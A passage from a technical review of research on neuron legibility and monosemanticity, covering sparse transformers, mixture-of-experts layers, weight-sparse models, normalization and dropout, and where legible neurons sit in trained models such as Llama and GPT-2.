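For each sparse neuron, the researchers averaged the dense neurons' activity over the tokens on which it fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. For a typical dense neuron, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the accompanying activity. The two figures are consistent because there are eight times as many sparse neurons, and 20 × 8 = 160. One dense neuron mixed four sparse neurons, which deal with body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon".

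The figure of 150 probably overstates the mixing. Up to eight sparse neurons fire on the same token, so a dense neuron that copied just one of them would still appear to be associated with the others. As a separate check, the researchers averaged the weights of the sparse neurons associated with each dense neuron and compared the result with the dense neuron's own weights. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. The dense neurons are real mixtures of the sparse ones, but the averages account for only about a third of their squared weights (0.60² = 0.36).

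Korznikov and colleagues also report that sparse neurons that often fire together ended up on overlapping sets of dense neurons. Their measurement makes some overlap inevitable. If two sparse neurons always fired on the same tokens, the average dense activity would be identical for both, even if separate dense neurons represented them. The result therefore may not contradict the toy models, in which features share neurons most readily if they rarely occur together. A better test would use tokens on which only one of the two sparse neurons fires.

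The known neurons can also be used to test other methods. The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the same layer, each with 8,192 units, of which eight could be active at once. They then matched each true neuron with the unit that wrote the most similar vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. An SAE can therefore miss a layer's neurons even when the layer's output is exactly the kind of sum that the SAE assumes.

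### How far the result carries

One hundred neurons are enough to show that the average score improved, since the gap of 0.2 between the sparse model and the width-matched one is more than five times its standard error. But the sample gives little information about exceptions. Even if the researchers judged all 20 of the closely examined neurons correctly, a sample of 20 would have about a 5% chance of including no neurons without a clear theme if 14% of the model's neurons lacked one. The balanced test also barely penalizes descriptions that are too broad.

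The researchers measured legibility at only one limit, K = 8, so their results don't show how legibility changes as the limit tightens. A looser limit might make neurons nearly as legible with a smaller increase in loss, which their formula can estimate. The researchers have released all 35 models, so anyone could check this without training new ones.

The larger uncertainty is about the data, which consists of children's stories with a small vocabulary and repetitive plots. The researchers note that most of the neurons respond to surface patterns, characters' states and simple story conventions. In such a narrow domain, 8,192 neurons per layer may cover most of the useful features. General web text has many more features, and the toy model results suggest that features will share neurons when they outnumber them.

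Bricken and colleagues' finding that neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time does not contradict this. In their example, one neuron has to represent four features. With four neurons, one for each feature, the model would predict perfectly, so mixing them would not improve its predictions. A limit on activity probably works only if the layer is also wide enough, and the Sparse Transformer doesn't show how wide that would be for a large model.

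### Experts as blocks of neurons

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with several smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and picks the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Many of the largest language models use this design because it lets them have more parameters without using every parameter on every token.

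*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a layer is equivalent to one wide MLP. The wide MLP contains the neurons of all the experts and multiplies each neuron's activation by the weight the router gives its expert, which is zero for experts the router didn't pick. The limit therefore applies to whole experts, and every neuron in a chosen expert may fire.

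In practice, few of the neurons in a chosen expert fire strongly. In *Mixture of Neuron Experts*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2025) ranked these neurons by gate strength in several trained models and found that removing the weakest 60% barely affected performance. They then trained new models with a top-K rule inside each expert. Keeping the top half of each expert's neurons gave an average benchmark score of 45.7, compared with 45.0 for the standard design and 42.8 for keeping a random half. These models had 925 million parameters, and a version of the method also worked at 2.8 billion. Keeping half is a much looser limit than keeping 8 out of 8,192, and they did not measure legibility. Still, their results suggest that a top-K rule need not hurt performance in larger models.

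### Experts in a toy model

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) added experts and a router to the compression model of Elhage and colleagues. It compared a dense model that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions with models that divide the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and models with more experts stored fewer. Features in different experts can't interfere inside the hidden layer, so a router that sorts inputs well removes some of the interference that superposition would cause.

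The dense model had a lower loss, though, because superposition let it store more features overall. The models with experts came close to its performance only when they had many experts. These models also differed in how many experts were active at once (one, two or five). The researchers describe the weights in their measure in two ways, which agree only when one expert is active. Under one description, the formula itself would make models with more active experts appear to have less superposition. The comparison between the dense model and the four-expert model avoids this problem because only one of the four experts is active at a time.

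Chaudhari and colleagues call features "monosemantic" when they are not in superposition, and say that these features need not line up with neurons. The hidden layer has no activation function, as in the original toy model. The study supports the idea that experts reduce superposition, but it doesn't test whether the experts' neurons become legible.

### ReLU against GELU in a chess model

Yang and colleagues tested neurons directly in eight-layer models trained to predict the next character in records of chess games. Chess is convenient because the board provides a list of properties to look for. These properties are 768 yes-or-no facts, one for each combination of the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, such as whether the white king is on e1.

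The experiment used two measures. Coverage finds the neuron and threshold that best predict each fact, then averages the F1 scores across facts. Reconstruction uses only neurons that predict a fact with at least 95% precision. It marks the fact as true whenever any of these neurons fires, then compares the predicted board with the real one.

Their model, MoE-X, uses ReLU in its experts and a router that favours experts in which few neurons will be active. Every version in the comparison below has eight experts, each with 2,048 neurons, and uses two experts per token.

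| Activation function | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Standard | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| ReLU | Standard | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| GELU | Favours sparse experts | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | Favours sparse experts | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Replacing GELU with ReLU raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 but barely changed coverage. This can happen if ReLU produces neurons that are precise but narrow. Suppose two neurons each predict a fact with 95% precision, and each catches a different 40% of the cases. Each alone has an F1 score of 0.56, and coverage would count only that score. Together they catch 80% of the cases, and if their combined precision stays at 95%, their F1 score is 0.87. So ReLU seems to have made more neurons reliable when they fire, without giving the typical fact a single neuron that tracks it fully.

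The number of nonzero activations per token fell from about 4,091 with GELU to 313 with ReLU and the standard router, and to 166 with ReLU and the special router. The GELU count is slightly misleading because it includes activations that are practically zero. The special router nearly halved the number of nonzero activations in the ReLU experts but improved reconstruction by only 0.011.

In the dense version of the model, ReLU lowered coverage from 0.356 to 0.312 and reconstruction from 0.608 to 0.581, and SoLU did worse on both measures. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, making dense layers sparser with ReLU or top-K had usually improved coverage, although the sparsest layers were not always the best. The effect of ReLU on its own is therefore unsettled, even within this study.

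The advantage of MoE-X over the dense model is also harder to interpret than the ReLU comparison. Both models use 4,096 neurons per token, but MoE-X has 16,384 in total. Both scores are based on the best neurons found, so having more to choose from helps. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model. When trained from scratch, it scored 0.657 on reconstruction, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model with extra training, though its coverage was still a little higher (0.398 against 0.377). Much of the gain in reconstruction, from 0.608 to 0.840, therefore depends on how the researchers trained MoE-X.

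They also trained MoE-X on web text and tested 1,000 neurons with autointerpretation, drawing examples evenly from each tenth of the activation range. The smaller model's neurons did about as well as SAE units from GPT-2 Small. This test is more convincing than one that uses only top-activating examples, but it compares MoE-X with an SAE rather than with a dense model of the same size.

### Probing trained expert models

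The broadest evidence comes from *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), which applied the single-neuron probes introduced earlier to six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones. In most of these models, a neuron's activation is the product of an activation function's output and a second linear readout. The probes tested for 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX commands and elements of computer code. A single neuron in an expert often predicted a concept almost as well as 64 neurons together, while single neurons in dense models did noticeably worse. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts per token scored higher.

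The method favours the expert models in at least two ways. One is that the researchers started with equal numbers of tokens with and without each concept, but tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If 90% of those tokens have the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept has an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. Some of a neuron's apparent success may therefore be due to the router. The researchers acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, but they don't report correcting for this.

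They also kept only the best result for each concept. OLMoE-1B-7B has 1,024 experts to choose from (64 in each of 16 layers), while the dense OLMo-7B has only 32 layers. Models with sparser routing tend to have more experts and more selective filters, so both problems could also produce the reported trend. A fairer test would use all tokens, count a neuron as silent when the router doesn't pick its expert, and choose the best expert using separate data.

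Herbst and colleagues compared the two OLMo models to check whether total size explains their result. Both have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE has about a million MLP neurons and OLMo-7B about 350,000, so the number of neurons is not controlled. The studies control for quite different things:

| Comparison | Same training data? | Matched on | Main remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer and narrower dense model | Yes | Loss | Eight times as many sparse neurons |
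| Sparse Transformer and equally wide dense model | Yes | Number of neurons | Dense model has a lower loss |
| Toy models with and without experts | Yes | Total parameters | Dense model has a lower loss |
| MoE-X and dense chess model | Yes | Active parameters | Total neurons and training history |
| ReLU and GELU experts in chess | Yes | Total and active parameters | Chance variation between runs |
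| OLMoE and OLMo-7B | No | Total parameters, roughly | Data, number of neurons, filtered test tokens |

The Sparse Transformer and the ReLU experiment therefore provide the clearest evidence that sparse activity itself matters. The probes of trained models cover more realistic networks, but they don't isolate the effect of sparse activity.

### The case that experts remain polysemantic

Korznikov and colleagues, however, write that the units mixture-of-experts models activate remain polysemantic. Yang and colleagues give a reason to expect this: a standard expert is still a dense MLP, so its neurons face the same pressure to represent several features each as neurons in any other dense layer.

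Two recent papers report similar findings for whole experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that the features most closely associated with a single expert are often unrelated. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) also finds that individual experts respond to unrelated concepts, but the sequence of experts a token passes through is more consistent. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, colons took different paths through the 48 layers depending on whether they appeared in Python type annotations, introduced something in a sentence, or separated hours from minutes.

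These findings conflict with Herbst and colleagues' view that each expert specializes in a narrow task, but not necessarily with their results about neurons. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, so it could handle many unrelated topics while each neuron handled only one. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare randomly chosen expert neurons, across all the tokens the experts receive, with neurons from a dense model trained on the same data.

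### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

Another option is to limit the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code with as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They also limited activations mildly, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

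A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which favors features that line up with those coordinates too. Rotating the residual stream of an ordinary transformer need not change its output, but in a weight-sparse transformer the rotation would fill the weight matrices with nonzero values. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights also made the residual stream's activations sparser, as measured by kurtosis.

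The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with a similar loss. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. Very long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

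Some of the neurons and channels in these circuits had a single meaning across the whole training distribution, but others did not. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also did other things, though less so than in dense models. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its performance and made its circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues don't expect such models to become as efficient as dense ones.

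Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual connections. They removed one weight at a time, found the tokens on which the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those tokens. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, leave at most 25% to all other tokens, and apply to no more than half of the text. They then repeated the test on ten new samples of text. In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably. In two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. This pair gives the better-controlled comparison, because Gao and colleagues' model and the dense models used different data.

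One neuron in the sparse story model shows that a neuron's description can depend on where one measures its activation. Before the activation function, its largest positive values, between 3.5 and 3.9, occur on speech verbs such as "announced" and "whispered". Its most negative values, between −7.2 and −6.4, occur mostly on "is" and "are". Someone who looked at both ends of this range could reasonably call the neuron polysemantic.

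But GELU then leaves 3.7 almost unchanged and turns −7 into practically zero. The neuron's average value of −2 becomes about −0.05, so "is" and "are" have almost the same effect on the rest of the network as an average token. Measured after the activation function, as in most of the work described here, this is a neuron for speech verbs.

The negative values still help explain how the neuron works. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 most influential of its 86 nonzero input weights. Six raise its value on speech verbs, and three lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed". One lowers it on "would" and "could", although the rule for that weight fell well short of their threshold. Seven respond to punctuation, which may explain much of the negative response to "is" and "are", since these words often come shortly after a comma or full stop in the stories. The remaining three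 respond to narrower patterns, such as the word "as".

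## Experiment: normalization, dropout and training penalties

SoLU and the top-K rule are meant to make a network's neurons easier to understand. Normalization and dropout are mainly used to make training faster or more reliable and to reduce overfitting, but they can also affect legibility. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers built in the 2010s. More recent studies have added penalties to the training loss, some of which are meant to increase monosemanticity directly.

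### Three common techniques

Batch normalization standardizes each column of the activation table, which has a row for every input and a column for every neuron. During training, it subtracts the neuron's mean over a batch of inputs, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. After training, it uses fixed averages in place of the batch statistics, so it becomes a linear function.

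LayerNorm, described earlier, standardizes each row instead, so its division depends on the individual input (in a transformer, a single token) even after training.

Dropout sets randomly chosen cells to zero during training, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one neuron.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

A unit in a convolutional image classifier applies the same weights at every position, so it produces a map of activations across the image. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared these maps with labels on a collection of images. The labels cover about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and most mark individual pixels.

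Each unit had its own activation threshold, which it exceeded at 0.5% of positions. Those positions made up the unit's active region. The unit qualified as a detector for a concept if the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the active region and the concept divided by the total area they cover, was above 0.04. Only the concept with the highest ratio was counted for each unit, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

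The cutoff is lenient. If a unit and a concept cover equal areas, an overlap of about 8% is enough to pass. However, the ranking of networks stayed the same when Bau and colleagues changed the cutoff. The threshold gives every unit the same activation density, which makes units easier to compare but ignores their weaker activations. It also prevents units from passing for very common concepts. For a colour that covers 20% of all pixels, a unit could score at most about 0.025, even if it fired only on that colour.

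### What happened when the units were rotated

Bau and colleagues used this score to test whether individual units are more interpretable than random combinations of units. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that the two were equally interpretable. If so, randomly rotating a layer should leave its score roughly unchanged.

The test used AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognize scenes. Its last convolutional layer has 256 units. A random rotation replaced the units with 256 perpendicular mixtures of them, which detected 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the rotation doesn't affect what the network can do. The drop is good evidence that training had aligned concepts with individual units, as the argument about privileged bases suggests it might.

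Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found a similar pattern in how the network uses its units. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered AlexNet's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. With 365 classes, the worst drop will look large partly by chance, but removing a random direction did less damage to its worst-affected class than removing a unit did.

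### Batch normalization

Bau and colleagues also trained several versions of the same AlexNet. Three runs from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. Adding batch normalization to every convolutional layer sharply reduced the number, even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

They explained this by saying that batch normalization "whitens" the activations, which lets training rotate a layer's axes more easily and so has much the same effect as a random rotation. They presented this as an intuition and did not test it.

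A problem with the explanation is that batch normalization equalizes variance only across individual units, whereas full whitening would equalize it in every direction. Batch normalization leaves the correlations between units unchanged, so if two units have a correlation of 0.8, their sum still has nine times the variance of their difference. The activation function still treats the unit axes differently from other directions. If training merely rotated the concepts, some rotation of the batch-normalized layer should bring the missing detectors back. Searching for that rotation would test the explanation directly.

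Activation density is another possible explanation. If batch normalization comes just before a ReLU and the learned shift stays near zero, a unit will be active at roughly half of all positions. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which kept them inactive more often. Batch normalization can learn a negative shift as well, so this explanation would also need testing.

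Later results mostly agree. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalization reduced the damage that removing a unit did to the class it affected most, in every layer they examined. But networks with batch normalization can still have legible units. ResNet-152, which uses batch normalization throughout, had the most detectors of the architectures that Bau and colleagues compared. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, so it also had many more chances than AlexNet to match a concept.

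Width seems to matter, up to a point. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, it detected many more concepts, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little. They had also removed the fully connected layers that normally follow it, so width may not explain the whole increase.

### Dropout

The effect of dropout is less clear. The standard AlexNet applies it only to the fully connected layers near the output. When Bau and colleagues removed it, the last convolutional layer had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors.

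Zhou and colleagues instead added dropout to the convolutional layer itself, switching off half of its units at random during training. Removing any one unit then reduced accuracy on individual classes much less. That alone doesn't show that the units became less specialized, since dropout trains a network to cope with missing units. However, the number of interpretable units, measured with Network Dissection, also fell considerably. Overall accuracy was 2% lower, and units in the previous layer became more important to individual classes, perhaps to compensate.

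Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, got a different result with a different measure. They collected the 50 images that most strongly activated each neuron, cropped them to the relevant part, and used the vision model DINOv2 to turn each one into a vector. They then calculated three scores:

- Clarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of images for the same neuron.
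- Polysemanticity comes from splitting a neuron's images into two clusters, and is one minus the similarity between the clusters.
- Redundancy is the similarity between a neuron and its closest match elsewhere in the layer, averaged over all neurons.

Suppose a neuron's images are 25 nearly identical flamingos and 25 nearly identical canoes, and the two groups have a similarity of zero. Its clarity is 24/49, or about 49%, and its polysemanticity is 100%. In user studies, the correlation between these measures and people's judgments was above 0.74. But the measures use only the strongest activations, and they can underrate neurons that respond to rare features, because if fewer than 50 test images contain a feature, some of the neuron's 50 images have to show something else.

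Dreyer and colleagues trained four networks on 26 ImageNet classes, with and without 40% dropout, and measured neurons in the second-to-last layer. Separately, they added a penalty on the same layer's activations. The table gives percentages before and after each change. "BN" marks the version of VGG-13 with batch normalization.

| Network | Change | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
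| ResNet34 | Dropout | 45.0 → 44.0 | 91.9 → 92.3 | 84.3 → 83.4 |
| ResNet50 | Dropout | 47.1 → 47.9 | 89.6 → 89.9 | 88.9 → 89.6 |
| VGG-13 | Dropout | 41.8 → 47.1 | 83.3 → 83.7 | 81.6 → 85.1 |
| VGG-13 (BN) | Dropout | 35.5 → 39.6 | 84.7 → 78.4 | 79.1 → 81.6 |
| ResNet34 | Activation penalty | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
| ResNet50 | Activation penalty | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 70.7 |
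| VGG-13 | Activation penalty | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| VGG-13 (BN) | Activation penalty | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

Dropout made neurons clearer in both VGG networks but had little effect on the ResNets. It also made the VGG neurons more redundant, which would make sense if several neurons learn the same feature so that the network can still detect it when one is dropped. Redundancy might partly explain why Zhou and colleagues got a different result, since a layer of clear but repetitive neurons would cover fewer concepts. But it doesn't explain why they found fewer interpretable units. The studies also differ in layer, task and amount of dropout, so we can't tell from them what dropout does in general.

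The two versions of VGG-13 also show the effect of batch normalization. Under the standard training recipe, clarity was about 6 points lower with batch normalization, in line with the earlier AlexNet result. But when Dreyer and colleagues trained without randomly cropping and flipping the images, the difference disappeared (34.3% without batch normalization and 35.6% with it).

### Penalizing activations

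The activation penalty had larger and more consistent effects. Clarity rose by 9 to 15 points in all four networks. Polysemanticity fell substantially in two and barely changed in the other two. Redundancy fell in every network except the batch-normalized VGG-13.

The penalty differs slightly from the L1 penalties in the toy models, which add up the sizes of all activations. Dreyer and colleagues divide this sum by the number of nonzero activations, so they penalize the average size of the active ones. This means that turning a neuron off can raise the penalty. If two neurons have activations of 4 and 1, the penalty is 2.5, but turning the weaker one off raises it to 4. This jump doesn't affect gradient descent, because the count changes only when an activation reaches zero. Gradient descent lowers all active neurons at the same rate, and the weak ones reach zero first, much as they would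 with an ordinary L1 penalty.

The scores come without accuracy figures for the same networks, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, was lost for the gain in clarity. In one case, the choice of task had a comparable effect. ResNet50 had a clarity of 29.8% when it only had to distinguish animals from objects, and 44.3% when it had to distinguish all 26 classes. Specific neurons may be more useful when a network has to make finer distinctions.

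### Removing LayerNorm from language models

Most transformers apply LayerNorm, or a close variant, to the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer and again before the final output. (SoLU models add an extra LayerNorm, which acts on neuron activations.) LayerNorm complicates interpretability because it divides by the standard deviation of its input. Each part of the network changes that standard deviation, and therefore changes how strongly the other parts affect later layers.

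Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced this standard deviation with a fixed average in GPT-2 Small. Replacing it everywhere at once broke the model irreparably. Replacing it in one place at a time, with a little further training after each step, worked and took about 500 million tokens of text. The loss rose by up to 0.05, which Heimersheim estimated was equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

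In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL. They added a penalty that keeps the standard deviation similar from token to token. The loss on web text was 0.014 to 0.067 higher than in models that had the same amount of further training but kept LayerNorm, and more training did not close the gap.

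Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL raised its average loss on the Pile, a broader collection of text, from 2.44 to about 130, although the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. A very small number of sequences caused the jump in the average. When Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences with tokens that never occur in the web text, the loss was only 0.025 higher than the original model's. LayerNorm may therefore matter more for unusual inputs than the average loss suggests.

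Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact. This common method estimates how much a component, such as an attention head, directly raises or lowers the model's score for a possible next token. It normally treats the standard deviation in the final LayerNorm as fixed, although removing the component would change it. In the original GPT-2 Small, the resulting error averaged 49% of the size of the true effect. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero because the path from the component to the output is linear.

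Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if part of the network's activity came from a different prompt. Many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, but the errors were about as large without it, so other nonlinear parts of the network are probably responsible.

Removing LayerNorm also changed what some neurons do. "Confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer write large vectors that affect all possible next tokens almost equally. They act mainly by increasing the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, which shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less certain. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing LayerNorm. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages increased the original model's loss but didn't change the loss of the model without LayerNorm,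 which was also overconfident. A neuron can therefore lose its role in the network even if the description of when it fires stays the same.

Neither Heimersheim nor Baroni and colleagues measured whether neurons became more legible. There is no strong reason to expect a large change, because the neurons learned most of what they respond to before LayerNorm was removed, and their activation function did not change. Baroni and colleagues have released their models, including comparison models that kept LayerNorm, so other researchers could run autointerpretation on both kinds.

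### Should training suppress monosemantic neurons or encourage them?

Some researchers have tried to change monosemanticity directly, with opposite aims. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, start from the idea that larger language models have fewer monosemantic neurons, and that this may be part of why they perform better. They therefore penalize activity that looks monosemantic. Their Monosemanticity Score for an activation z is

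(z − z̄)² / S²

where z̄ is the neuron's mean and S² its variance. The score shows how unusual an activation is for that neuron, but takes no account of what the input contains. For a neuron that is either on or off and has density d, the score when it is on is (1 − d)/d, which is 99 at a density of 1% and 9 at a density of 10%. Like density itself, the score therefore can't distinguish a neuron for one feature from a neuron for several rarer ones.

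Wang and colleagues checked the score against neurons that single-neuron probes had identified as monosemantic. These neurons scored much higher when their feature was present, and higher than randomly chosen neurons. This shows that monosemantic neurons tend to score highly, but not that a high score implies monosemanticity. The score also fell as models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which could mean that neurons became more polysemantic or just that large activations became less rare.

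They trained Pythia models of three sizes for a tenth of the usual number of steps, penalizing the highest-scoring 2% of activations in two middle layers. Average accuracy on three question-answering tests rose by roughly one percentage point, a relative gain of about 2%. Ordinary dropout did as well in one of the six comparisons. Every model scored below 25% on the hardest test, about what guessing would achieve on its mostly four-choice questions, so differences there mean little.

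The penalty has two further weaknesses as a test of monosemanticity. It acts on the output of whole transformer blocks, which is the residual stream, not a set of neurons. It also leaves out the variance, so the network can reduce the penalty by shrinking all activations, which doesn't change the Monosemanticity Score.

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) had already disputed an earlier version of this argument. Using a measure based on each neuron's input weights and bias, they found no consistent relationship between monosemanticity and model size. For example, GPT-2 Large and XL scored higher than GPT-2 Medium, but the larger GPT-Neo 2.7B scored lower than all three.

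They proposed encouraging monosemanticity during direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. As a stand-in for monosemanticity, they measured how much MLP activations differ between inputs, using one minus the cosine similarity. DPO increased this difference, and they added a penalty to increase it further.

| Model | Test | DPO | DPO with the penalty |
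|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Toxicity | 44.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Reframing negative thoughts | 45.6 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Sycophancy | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Toxicity | 56.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Reframing negative thoughts | 78.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Sycophancy | 13.3 | 17.8 |

The scores are percentages of responses that GPT-3.5 judged acceptable. The gains are substantial for Llama 2 and smaller for Llama 3, where an L1 penalty did slightly better on toxicity (58.0).

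But cosine similarity doesn't change when a layer is rotated, so the rotation that removed 80% of AlexNet's concept detectors would not have affected it. The measure can show that a network represents different inputs differently, but not whether individual neurons have a single meaning.

The two sets of results therefore need not conflict. Suppose a layer has 16 neurons and receives 16 equally common kinds of input. With one neuron for each kind, the activations for different inputs are perpendicular, and an active neuron has a Monosemanticity Score of 15. In another code, every neuron is at 1 for ten kinds of input and at −1 for the other six. The activations can still be perpendicular, but no neuron's Monosemanticity Score exceeds 1.7. The two codes do equally well on Yan and colleagues' measure, and the second does better on Wang and colleagues' score, so a network could satisfy both.

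The experiments also differ in training stage and task. Yan and colleagues attribute much of their gain to less overfitting on small sets of preference data, while Wang and colleagues penalized a model that was learning to predict text from scratch. Either penalty might help for reasons unrelated to monosemanticity. To settle the question, researchers would need to apply both penalties to neurons in the same model and measure both performance and legibility, using examples from the full range of activations.

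## Observation: where in trained models the legible neurons are

Most researchers study networks that someone else has trained, so they cannot change the activation function or add a penalty. They can choose which layer to study and where inside it to read the activations. Neurons at two places in the same layer can differ greatly in legibility, even when only one matrix separates them.

### Before or after the down-projection

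Each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. The layer's last matrix, the down-projection, turns their activations into 4,096 outputs, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies that compared neurons with SAE units often treated those outputs as the neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that this made neurons look worse than they are.

To compare the two sites, they used pairs of unfinished sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parent" and "The parents". They measured how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one (for "The parents", "are" rather than "is"). For each of the four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs to estimate how much each coordinate contributes to this difference. They then built circuits from the coordinates with the largest contributions and tested them on 40 new pairs. A neuron counts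 separately at each token position, so a circuit of 200 may contain fewer than 200 different neurons.

In Llama, the circuits made from activations were about 100 times smaller than those made from outputs. The ratio was roughly the same in Gemma 2 2B, and the gap was also large in Gemma 2 9B.

The privileged-basis explanation fits this well. A firing neuron adds a vector that usually has nonzero entries in all 4,096 output coordinates. A circuit made from activations before the down-projection needs only one coordinate to include that neuron's whole contribution. A circuit made from outputs needs about 3,700 to include 90% of it, if the vector's entries all contribute equally. Without a privileged basis, there is no particular reason for training to concentrate the vector in a few coordinates.

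The site also affects which layers seem to matter. The highest-scoring outputs came mostly from the model's last two layers, while the highest-scoring activations came from throughout its depth.

The factor of 100 comes from integrated gradients, the older of the two attribution methods. It moves a coordinate in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and averages the gradient along the way. The better method, relevance patching (RelP), treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers for a given sentence, and it closed the gap with SAE units at about 200 neurons. RelP also improved the circuits made from raw outputs, so with this method the two sites may not differ by a factor of 100.

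### What the neurons in a circuit do

Arora and colleagues also looked at what individual neurons in a circuit respond to. They asked the chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons that contributed heavily to the answer. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activity changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 usually switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

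These neurons have clear roles, but the researchers chose them for their descriptions, and they make up only 9% of the 257. Judging how legible the whole circuit is would require examining a random sample of the rest. The connections are also hard to read, since a circuit for the agreement task needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach 80% faithfulness.

Sentence templates may also make circuits look tidier than they would on varied text. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models. Each circuit contained the 10% of neurons with the highest scores for that example. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up only about 4% of each example's circuit in the median case. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers instead, the recurring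 components made up 78% or 89%, depending on the attribution method.

The low figure for neurons partly reflects the size of the circuits. The models have about 230,000 to 350,000 neurons each, so 10% is at least 23,000, and 4% of that is still about 900, several times the size of Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit. But Li and Subramani also found much lower reuse for neurons than for larger components at every other circuit size they tried.

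The recurring neurons were fairly specific to their task, since removing them lowered accuracy on that task far more than removing another task's neurons did. But which neurons recurred depended heavily on the method. The sets from integrated gradients and RelP had a Jaccard index of 0.16 (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either). If the two sets are equal in size, only about 28% of each is also in the other. Researchers who use circuits to choose neurons to study should therefore check whether another method selects the same ones.

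### Gated neurons have two inputs

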